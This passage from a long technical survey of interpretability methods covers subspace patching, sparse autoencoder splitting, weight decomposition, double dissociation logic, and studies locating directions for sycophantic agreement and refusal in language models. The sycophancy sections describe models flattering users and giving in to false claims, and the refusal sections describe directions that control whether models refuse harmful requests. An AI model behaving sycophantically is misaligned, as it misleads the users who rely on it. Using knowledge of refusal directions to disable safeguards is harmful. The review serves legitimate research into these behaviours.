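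Wu and colleagues also dispute the size of the effect in GPT-2. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they interpret the low figure as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage of the margin can mislead, since a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the margin but changes nothing in practice. That is true when the margin is tiny, but the average margin in this task is about 3.5, and removing 46.7% of it divides the odds in favour of "Mary" by roughly five. A patch to one of several components should count as having an effect even if it doesn't flip the answer by itself.

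Their objection to the factual experiments is stronger. There the optimiser learned each direction from one pair of facts, and Makelov and colleagues tested it on the same pair, so it may have learned only to produce one answer. (The experiments on names did use new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.)

Both papers support much the same precautions. An experimenter can patch the whole component as well as the direction inside it, and be suspicious if the direction has a much larger effect. They can remove the part of the direction that later components ignore, check that ordinary inputs vary along the rest, and test on examples that weren't used in the optimisation. It also helps to identify which components write to the direction and which read from it. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues computed, without using the model's answers, the direction that most strongly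 shifts the name movers' attention between the names. Its cosine similarity with the optimised direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions, and the S-inhibition heads write to the optimised direction. These results are good evidence that the stream contains a separate position signal.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without a hypothesis, so it seemed at first that a large enough one might list all of a layer's basic features. According to Leask and colleagues, such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic, by which they mean that no feature is made of smaller ones. They call units that meet all three conditions canonical.

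A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how active latent $i$ is, $d_i$ is its direction, called the decoder direction, and $b$ is a constant. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then compared them by "stitching", which means adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the two dictionaries were already representing the same thing, and the stitched version now counts it twice.

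The larger dictionary, with 1,536 latents, had both new latents and latents that overlapped with those in the smaller dictionary of 768. One new latent represented "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. As a shortcut, Leask and colleagues counted a latent as new if its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding all the new latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, which shows that it was incomplete. The overlapping latents could replace their counterparts, and by alternating additions and replacements, they moved smoothly from one dictionary size to the next.

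Some overlapping latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary because the training objective penalises active latents. Suppose each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents can describe every input, but two must be active each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one must be active. An autoencoder with enough latents therefore lowers its sparsity penalty by learning "blue square", even if the model treats colour and shape as separate.

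### The Einstein latent

To see how far this goes, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. The first had 49,152 latents. The second, which they call a meta-SAE, had to rebuild all 49,152 directions from just 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each:

$$d_i \approx c + \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j.$$

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary, so many latents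 in large dictionaries seem to be combinations of latents from small ones.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is too much to be chance, since by a rough calculation the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would explain about 5%. But almost half the variance remains unexplained. "Scientist plus German plus famous" is an incomplete description of the Einstein direction, and the remainder may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

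### Training latents that resist splitting

If the sparsity penalty encourages combined latents, another penalty might discourage them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two autoencoders together. The meta-SAE keeps trying to rebuild the main autoencoder's directions, and the main one pays a penalty for each direction that is easy to rebuild:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

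Here $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $d_i$. The penalty is close to 1 when the two nearly match and close to 0 when they are far apart, and $\sigma$ sets how far apart they must be for the penalty to become small.

On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% but increased the reconstruction error by 9.3%. It also raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248. This score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to tell real examples from altered ones.

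These gains are small and uneven. Only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary autoencoder. Levinson writes that the effect grows steadily with the penalty, but even at the strongest penalty the correlations were only 2.6% to 3.8% higher than without it. In one example, a latent for "too" split into latents for "too hot" and "me too", and in another, a latent for "let" split into three. Only one of these five new latents scored higher than the latent it replaced, by 0.005. The clearest split came from the larger Gemma 2 9B, where a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and one for web browsers.

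### A sum of parts or parts in use

Both studies concern how one direction can be written as a sum of others. Neither shows that the model uses the parts separately, which it must do for a latent to be decomposable in the experimental sense.

Two models could represent Einstein with the same direction, which a meta-SAE would split the same way in both, even if only the first model used the parts separately. In the first model, one later head might read the "German" part to answer questions about his nationality, while another reads the "scientist" part to answer questions about his work. In the second, a single neuron might fire only when the whole combination is strong enough, with all of the model's answers about Einstein depending on that neuron.

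An intervention can tell these models apart. In a sentence about Einstein, an experimenter could patch only the "German" direction, using the activation from a sentence about Marie Curie, a physicist who was not German. The experimenter could then patch only the "scientist" direction, using a sentence about Bach, a German who was not a scientist. If the language model uses the parts separately, the first patch should lower the score of "Germany" as Einstein's birthplace without changing the score of "physicist", and the second should do the reverse. If each patch damages both answers, the latent works as a unit for these questions, even if it can be neatly decomposed. The two directions probably overlap, so the experimenter would have to remove the overlap first, and all the precautions for subspace patches apply. Neither Leask and colleagues nor Levinson ran such an experiment.

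### Features that need more than one dimension

Splitting can also go too far. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a formal test for features that shouldn't be split into single directions. They treat a feature as a cloud of points, one for each input on which it appears. It is reducible if one can shift and rotate the axes so that the coordinates fall into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions:

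- The groups are independent: $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The cloud is a mixture, and in one part of it $b$ never varies, so that part has fewer dimensions.

Colour and shape meet the first condition if the mix of colours is the same for every shape. Two features that never appear together meet the second, because their points lie along two crossing lines. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly each condition holds. For independence, they find the rotation that minimises the mutual information between $a$ and $b$. For mixtures, they find the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band.

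Language models place the days of the week around a circle. Each day's position has two coordinates, which aren't independent under any rotation. If one coordinate took $m$ values and the other $n$, independence would require all $mn$ combinations to occur, so $mn$ would have to equal seven. Since seven is prime, one coordinate would have to be constant, which would put all the days on a straight line instead of a circle. The circle also isn't well described as a mixture of one-dimensional features, because no line passes through more than two of seven evenly spaced points.

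A feature whose values lie on a circle can still be reducible. For example, four equally common seasons spaced evenly around a circle form the corners of a square, and a suitable rotation turns them into two independent yes-or-no coordinates.

Like the meta-SAE, this test shows only how activations are arranged, not how the model uses them. Engels and colleagues therefore also intervened on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and changed the models' answers. Patching only one of the circle's two coordinates would usually produce a point that corresponds to no day.

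### Splitting the weights

Directions and latents describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition splits the weights that perform it. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues made it cheaper the same year by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along $V_c$ and writes that amount along $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces are trained to sum to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Those not needed on that input must be removable in any combination. Only removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because two pieces with opposite effects could cancel out, hiding that each matters by itself.

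The first versions worked mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They tried random combinations of removals and also used an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones. About 10,000 pieces had a role, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each token.

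These pieces often span multiple heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, and ablating the query piece reduces that attention in those heads. A researcher who treated each head as a unit would have found several partial previous-token heads instead of one mechanism spread over the layer.

Researchers can also test the pieces together. After a prompt with an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating one MLP piece lowered this to 0.158, ablating another lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. In probability, the joint loss is 0.19 smaller than the sum of the separate losses. In log-odds, the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint loss is 3.22, so the losses nearly add up on this one prompt.

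A piece belongs to a single weight matrix, while a mechanism usually spans several, so researchers still have to group the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by merging pieces that tend to matter at the same token, but they rarely used the resulting groups and didn't tune the procedure carefully. The procedure also can't connect pieces that do one job at different tokens, as the query and key pieces of an induction head may. Decomposing the weights provides better candidates for a cluster's members, but it doesn't determine which of them belong together.

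Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, come closest to the experiment that is still missing for the Einstein latent. They decomposed only the weights that a 12-layer model uses to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Some of the 248 pieces mattered for only one of the two prompts. Ablating the pieces specific to "np" erased that completion, ablating those specific to "pd" erased the other, and the model's output on other text hardly changed. They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np".

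Successful edits alone would be weak evidence, because Makelov and colleagues found that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. But training also required that removing the pieces not harm performance on other text, and it never optimised for the exchange. The model therefore does seem to use these pieces separately, though Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

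### Whether splitting reaches a bottom

The best evidence that splitting reaches a limit comes from Bushnaq and colleagues. They repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available pieces, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time (by a slightly different count from the one above). If the method could always split further, extra capacity should have produced more pieces. It did for transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP layer, which used nearly every available latent.

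However, the number of pieces can be stable even when the pieces themselves are not. When the researchers decomposed the same model from two random starting points, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The method also can't split a piece further than one read direction and one write direction, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when the activation pointed along the read direction and one when it pointed the opposite way. Removing supposedly unneeded pieces can also change the model's behaviour. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of removals, the model's predictions had shifted moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2 and the model no longer showed its original behaviour.

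Leask and colleagues take the opposite view, at least for autoencoders. They found no dictionary size at which the latents are complete and no longer combinations, and they suggest choosing the size that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their evidence covers one family of methods, and the sparsity penalty explains much of it, so it doesn't show that the model itself has no smallest parts.

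Neither side yet has a full list of parts for any large model, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe even their explanations of the small model's behaviour as incomplete. Testing one proposed mechanism does not require such a list. Makelov and colleagues could find and check the position signal without identifying everything else in the layer.

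## Changing one behaviour without changing another

When Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated pieces of a model's weights, the model stopped producing one memorised completion but still produced another. Their result can be shown in a table with a row for each intervention and a column for each behaviour.

| Pieces ablated | Completing "import numpy as" with "np" | Completing "import pandas as" with "pd" |
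|---|---|---|
| Those specific to "np" | Lost | Kept |
| Those specific to "pd" | Kept | Lost |

Either row alone is a single dissociation, in which an intervention changes one behaviour but not another. Together they form a double dissociation, because the second intervention changes only the behaviour that the first left unchanged. Neuropsychologists have long used this reasoning to infer the brain's organisation from the effects of injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) gives the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

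### When one task is just harder

A single dissociation may mean only that one task needs more of something that both tasks use. Suppose a network has 100 interchangeable units and needs 20 of them to add small numbers and 80 to add large ones. Ablating any 50 units stops it from adding large numbers but not small ones. The network has no separate part for large numbers, and no ablation could produce the opposite result.

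Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on items that followed a rule and items that didn't, presenting some of each 20 times as often as the rest. When he removed connections at random, the network tended to lose items in the reverse order of learning. It lost rare exceptions first, although every item depended on the same connections.

One shared resource can even produce something that looks like a double dissociation. Imagine these accuracies after two levels of damage to the same resource:

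| Damage | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 60% |
| Severe | 20% | 50% |

Performance on task 1 holds up until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on task 2 drops early and levels off. Severe damage is worse than mild damage for both tasks, as one would expect if there is only one thing to damage. But comparing the two tasks at each level of damage makes it seem that mild damage impairs task 2 and severe damage impairs task 1. Bullinaria calls such patterns resource artefacts. To rule them out, an experimenter should compare the effects of the two interventions on each behaviour. A must harm behaviour 1 more than B does, and B must harm behaviour 2 more than A does.

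### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Some patients pass this test. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the brain processes the two kinds of word in separate places.

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, found the same crossed pattern in a network with no such division. They trained it to map written words to meanings, represented as sets of features, with more features for concrete words. For both kinds of word, a direct pathway produced a rough version of the meaning, and a clean-up pathway pulled this towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Damage to the direct pathway impaired abstract words more, because concrete words had more features for the clean-up pathway to use. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired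 concrete words more, because they relied on it more, although this difference was smaller.

Bullinaria replies that the network still has two parts with different jobs, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call a module. He and Chater had found that damage to a network without such a division produces only single dissociations if the network is large enough. In very small networks, one unit can matter so much for a few items that it acts as a module by itself. But Bullinaria allows that damage spread over an undivided network can produce a strong double dissociation if one class of items is irregular but common and the other is regular but rare.

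The choice of training items can also determine the direction of a dissociation. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, studied a model of how people name animals and artefacts. With one set of items, adding noise to the connections impaired animal naming more than artefact naming. With another set, cutting connections impaired artefact naming more.

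A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two interventions affect different things, but these may not correspond to the behaviours the experimenter chose to measure. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, describes the step from a double dissociation to separate modules as an inference to the best explanation, which leaves other explanations possible. Matching the test items for difficulty and frequency, and the interventions for overall damage, rules out some of these.

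Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) did the second of these in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They set weights to zero in five language models of about a billion parameters each and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after damage to MLPs and 56.8% after damage to attention. MLP damage more often produced vague or formulaic text, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and word form. This difference in symptoms was small, but it remained when they compared cases with a similar number of symptoms, so it doesn't come from one kind of damage being more severe. Roll and colleagues treat such results as a stress test of the model, not as a description of what each part normally does.

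An experimenter can also strengthen a behaviour instead of damaging it. This is especially useful because a general loss of capacity can't explain why a behaviour becomes more common.

### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Sycophancy in language models usually means excessive agreement with the user or excessive flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether the two come from one mechanism. They call it sycophantic agreement when a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, and genuine agreement when the user says 6 and the model answers 6. They treat praise of the user as a third behaviour, which can accompany either kind of agreement.

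A model may repeat a false claim because it can't answer the question correctly. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore first asked each question without any opinion from the user. They kept the question only if the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable one and the model gave it in at least 80% of 50 samples. The questions came from nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts.

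For each behaviour and layer, they averaged the residual stream at the end of responses that showed the behaviour ($D^+$) and subtracted the average for responses that didn't ($D^-$):

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-} h(x).$$

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They then diverged, and by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. They partly realigned from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

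In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, these directions classified 5,763 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as sycophantic, 4,213 as genuine agreement and 24 as disagreement. The early layers therefore distinguish agreement from disagreement very well, but barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement. In late layers, the directions classified 9,251 of the 10,000 correctly.

A difference in direction doesn't show that the model uses the two signals separately, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model by adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream as it ran. The table gives the average change across the layers of Qwen3-30B, in percentage points.

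| Direction used | Change in the behaviour it targets | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

Steering was also selective in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, although praise steering in the Llama model changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. The directions were also similar and then separate in four more models from three families.

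Other researchers had already steered "sycophancy" with a single direction. This is consistent with the result, because steering along a direction that mixes several signals changes all of them. An intervention that changes two behaviours together is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

### Could there be a single dial for agreement?

The steering results for the two kinds of agreement are weaker than they look because Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement only up and genuine agreement only down. The filter had removed every question that was difficult for the model, so the unsteered model already agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones.

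A single mechanism that controls agreement would give the same result. Strengthening it would make the model accept false claims but could not raise its agreement with true claims, which was already at the maximum. Weakening it would make the model reject true claims but could barely lower its agreement with false claims, which was already near zero.

A harder set of questions, without the filter, provides a better test. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with a false claim and 6.2% agreed with a true one. Adding each direction at the same strength changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

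| Direction added | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Praise | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Both rates had room to rise, and each agreement direction raised its own behaviour more than the other direction did. A single mechanism controlling both behaviours can't explain this. The effects are small, but they are better evidence of a double dissociation than the larger effects on the easy questions.

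Results were mixed in test conversations where users kept pressing a false belief. The direction for sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals, respectively).

Ruling out a single dial still doesn't establish a separate mechanism for each kind of agreement. The model might instead have one signal for agreeing with the user and another for whether its answer is true. Let $a$ be the direction from disagreement to agreement and $t$ the direction from false answers to true ones. If the two signals simply add, and all four combinations are equally common, the averaging formula gives

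$$w_{\text{sycophantic}} \propto a - t, \qquad w_{\text{genuine}} \propto a + t.$$

If $a$ and $t$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these directions is

$$\frac{|a|^2 - |t|^2}{|a|^2 + |t|^2}.$$

This value is close to 1 when the truth signal is weak, and it falls to 0.07 when the truth signal is 93% as strong as the agreement signal. The separation between layers 10 and 25 could therefore mean only that the model computes whether the answer is true.

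This account also predicts selective steering. Adding $a - t$ pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. Both effects favour repeating the user's claim when it is false, but they oppose each other when it is true. Adding $a + t$ produces effects that reinforce each other on true claims and oppose each other on false ones. As in Plaut and Shallice's network, the mechanism would have two real parts, each involved in both of the behaviours that dissociate.

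Vennemeyer and colleagues say the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty is still an open question. Steering along their two directions can't answer it, because those directions span the same plane as $a$ and $t$. It would help to find out which heads and neurons write each signal and which read it.

On either account, whether agreement is decomposable depends on the layer. A researcher who tested only layer 5 would find one agreement signal that no tested direction splits, while a researcher who tested layer 25 would find two. Selective steering first appears around layer 20. The evidence that praise is separate from agreement doesn't depend on the layer, because the praise direction differs from the others at every depth. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the praise into the responses they used to find its direction, so the direction may appear in early layers partly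 because the model recognizes flattering words.

### Dividing sycophantic agreement again

Researchers looked for further divisions in two studies from July 2026. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user objects, and the assistant either holds its position or accepts the claim. In the opinion conversations, the assistant starts out neutral and either stays neutral or adopts the user's view.

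They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise one kind of sycophancy and then tested it on the other. The first two columns of results give the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Factual probe on facts / opinions | Opinion probe on opinions / facts | Cosine similarity of steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.70 | −0.11 |

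In Gemma, the two kinds of sycophancy look almost like one. In Llama they are more distinct, but only the opinion direction is clearly selective. Steering with it moved the rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 points and factual sycophancy over 11. Steering with the factual direction moved factual sycophancy over 22 points and opinion sycophancy over 19. Each behaviour still moved more under its own direction than under the other, which suggests two overlapping mechanisms, or at least two signals with different weights.

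Baez and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama further by steering with separate directions for factual and opinion sycophancy than with a combined direction. The combined direction could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many answers became unclear, while separate directions reached 9% and 7%. They caution that their factual and opinion conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, which could make the two kinds of sycophancy look more distinct than they are.

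### Heads that matter more for one mode

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides sycophancy by motive instead of topic. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to play three characters, one who agrees out of warmth, one who agrees to win approval and one who agrees to avoid conflict, and placed each in the same 948 social situations. The answers were hard to tell apart, but a probe identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

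That separation is weak evidence of three mechanisms, because the prompt included instructions describing the character and the probe may have detected their effects. Without the instructions, when only the situation suggested a motive, a probe at layer 18 still identified the motive 96.7% of the time. But those situations differed in wording, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such regularities in the text could explain the separation.

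They then ablated 96 attention heads one at a time and measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They called a head selective for a mode if ablating it had more than 1.5 times the effect in that mode than it had on average in the other two. By this standard, 26 heads were selective for the warm mode and none for the other two.

These results are at most a set of single dissociations. Jain and colleagues conclude that the warm mode has dedicated heads, but the same pattern could appear if the warm mode's predictions were easier to disturb. They list results for six heads in layer 22, and ablating each one affected the warm mode most, including two heads that they describe as a hub shared by all modes.

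Their group ablations show that the warm mode is not more fragile under every kind of damage. Ablating ten heads together had an effect of 0.070 in the warm mode, which was 4.4% of the effect of ablating a full layer. In the approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding modes, the effects were 0.052 and 0.061, or 1.6% and 1.7% of the full-layer effect. These percentages imply that ablating a full layer had an effect of about 1.6 in the warm mode and more than 3 in each of the others. The warm mode may still be more sensitive to small disturbances. Random disturbances of the same size as the head ablations would be a suitable comparison.

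Jain and colleagues also ablated pairs of heads in the warm mode. They called a pair synergistic when the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, and redundant when it was smaller.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
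| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

None of these ratios requires the heads to interact. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. Suppose that ablating one head shifts the logits by $u$, ablating another shifts them by $v$, and ablating both shifts them by exactly $u + v$. With lengths measured in the way that KL divergence weights tokens, the ratio is then

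$$\frac{|u+v|^2}{|u|^2+|v|^2} = 1 + \frac{2\,u\cdot v}{|u|^2+|v|^2}.$$

It is 2 if the two shifts are identical, 1 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are equal and opposite. All six pairs fall within this range, so the "synergistic" heads may just push the predictions in similar directions.

The heads in the "redundant" pairs are even less likely to be the mutually substitutable backups that Jain and colleagues call them. If two heads can substitute for each other, ablating both should do more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. Here, ablating both did less damage than ablating the more important one alone. (The separate effects summed to 0.019, so the larger was at least 0.0095, while the joint effect was 0.004.) The heads probably push the predictions in opposing directions, so that ablating one partly cancels the effect of ablating the other.

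### Where the three studies agree

All three studies find distinct representations within behaviour that usually goes by one name. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues, Jain and colleagues also find a large shared signal. The three modes in Jain and colleagues' study all moved the residual stream in much the same direction away from a neutral character and differed mainly in less prominent directions. The modes were furthest apart at layer 18 and became more alike in later layers, much as the two kinds of agreement partly realigned in Qwen.

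The studies differ on how far these representations can be controlled separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues found selective effects in every model they steered. Baez and colleagues found only partly selective effects, and in only one of two models. Jain and colleagues found that removing a mode's main directions from the residual stream had less than 7% of the effect of removing the full layer, and that the modes mostly used the same heads. They didn't try to steer the model from one mode to another.

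These results don't contradict each other, because the studies divide sycophancy in different ways. Of the conversations Baez and colleagues use, only the factual ones closely resemble what Vennemeyer and colleagues call sycophantic agreement, and neither study varies the motive for agreeing. A double dissociation in one model may not hold in another, and distinct directions in the residual stream don't have to come from distinct attention heads.

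### Refusal and more than one direction

Research on why models refuse harmful requests took a similar course. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described refusal as depending on a single direction in activation space. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues then found several directions that influence it, including regions of directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The earlier finding showed that one direction was enough to control refusal, which doesn't rule out others.

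Several directions could still be different handles on the same mechanism. Researchers often take perpendicular directions to be independent, because removing one from an activation $x$ leaves the other's coordinate unchanged. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and $v$ has unit length, then

$$r^\top(x - vv^\top x) = r^\top x.$$

Removing $v$ leaves the coordinate along a perpendicular direction $r$ unchanged only at the layer where the removal takes place. Suppose an activation has coordinates 2 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second whenever the first is positive. The activation goes from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 3)$. If an experimenter removes $v$ before that layer, the activation starts at $(0, 1)$ and stays there, so its coordinate along $r$ ends up at 1 instead of 3. Wollschläger and colleagues found pairs of perpendicular refusal directions in which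 intervening on either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let $x_\ell$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ in a normal run, and $x_\ell^{-\mu}$ the activation in a run with direction $\mu$ removed. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos(x_\ell, \lambda) = \cos(x_\ell^{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x_\ell, \mu) = \cos(x_\ell^{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

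In words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other. In the example above, $r$ and $v$ fail this test. Real directions satisfy it only approximately, partly because removing any component shortens the activation, which slightly raises its cosine similarity with the remaining components.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that nearly satisfy the criterion, and intervening on more of them at once had a larger effect. They conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence for separate signals is good, but the signals could still meet in one later component that determines whether the model refuses. Intervening on several inputs to that component would also have a larger effect than intervening on one. The results also contain no dissociation, because every direction affects the same behaviour. An experimenter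 could look for one by testing whether each direction affects refusal of a different kind of request.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025), which Vennemeyer and colleagues cite, describes a dissociation at an earlier stage, between a model's judgement that a request is harmful and its decision to refuse. If the two are separable, a model could refuse a request it represents as harmless or comply with one it represents as harmful. A researcher who observed only whether the model refused could mistake either case for an error of judgement.

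## Tests that a set of components works as one mechanism

A double dissociation can show that two sets of components have different functions, but not that the components in either set work together. Researchers who propose a circuit therefore test the set as a whole, often with criteria that Wang and colleagues introduced for their circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

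Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the proposed set, and $F(C)$ the average logit margin when the experimenter ablates every head outside $C$ and leaves the MLPs intact. The set is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, which means that it can do the task without the other heads. The full model's margin is 3.56 and the 26-head circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 87% of the margin.

A set can be faithful even if it leaves out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues also tried a circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, and its margin differed from the full model's by only 0.1. By this measure, it is better than their larger circuit. But when they removed the three name movers from the full model, it lost only 5% of its margin, because the backups that the smaller circuit leaves out took over.

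Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. A set is complete if it still matches the full model after the experimenter removes the same components from both, so for every subset $K$ of $C$,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either works. One of the circuits is perfectly faithful by itself. But if $K$ is that whole circuit, nothing remains of the proposed set, while the full model still gives the right answer.

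The 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small differences for this circuit, which suggested that it was complete. The 13-head circuit clearly failed these tests. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, nearly the model's whole margin, and was about as large for the 13-head circuit. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes in ways that Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret.

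A set is minimal if no member is idle. For every component $v$ in $C$, there must be some set $K$ of other members for which

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

is large. The experimenter has to be able to remove $K$ first because a backup head does little while the name movers work. With suitable choices of $K$, each of the 26 heads changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value. This is a low bar, since there are about 33 million possible choices of $K$ for each head, and some heads outside the circuit might clear it too.

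These definitions don't specify how small or large a difference has to be. In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical hypothesis tests and applied them to six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while circuits found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation, which keeps its error guarantees no matter when the researcher stops testing. That would suit searches like the one for damaging subsets, where each result affects what the researcher tries next.

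### How two mechanisms can pass as one

Suppose a model's margin on the Mary and John task is 3.5. Head A adds 2 by copying names that occur only once. Neuron B adds 1.5 by lowering the score of any word that appeared in the last few tokens, including "John". Neither affects the other, and nothing else in the model affects the margin.

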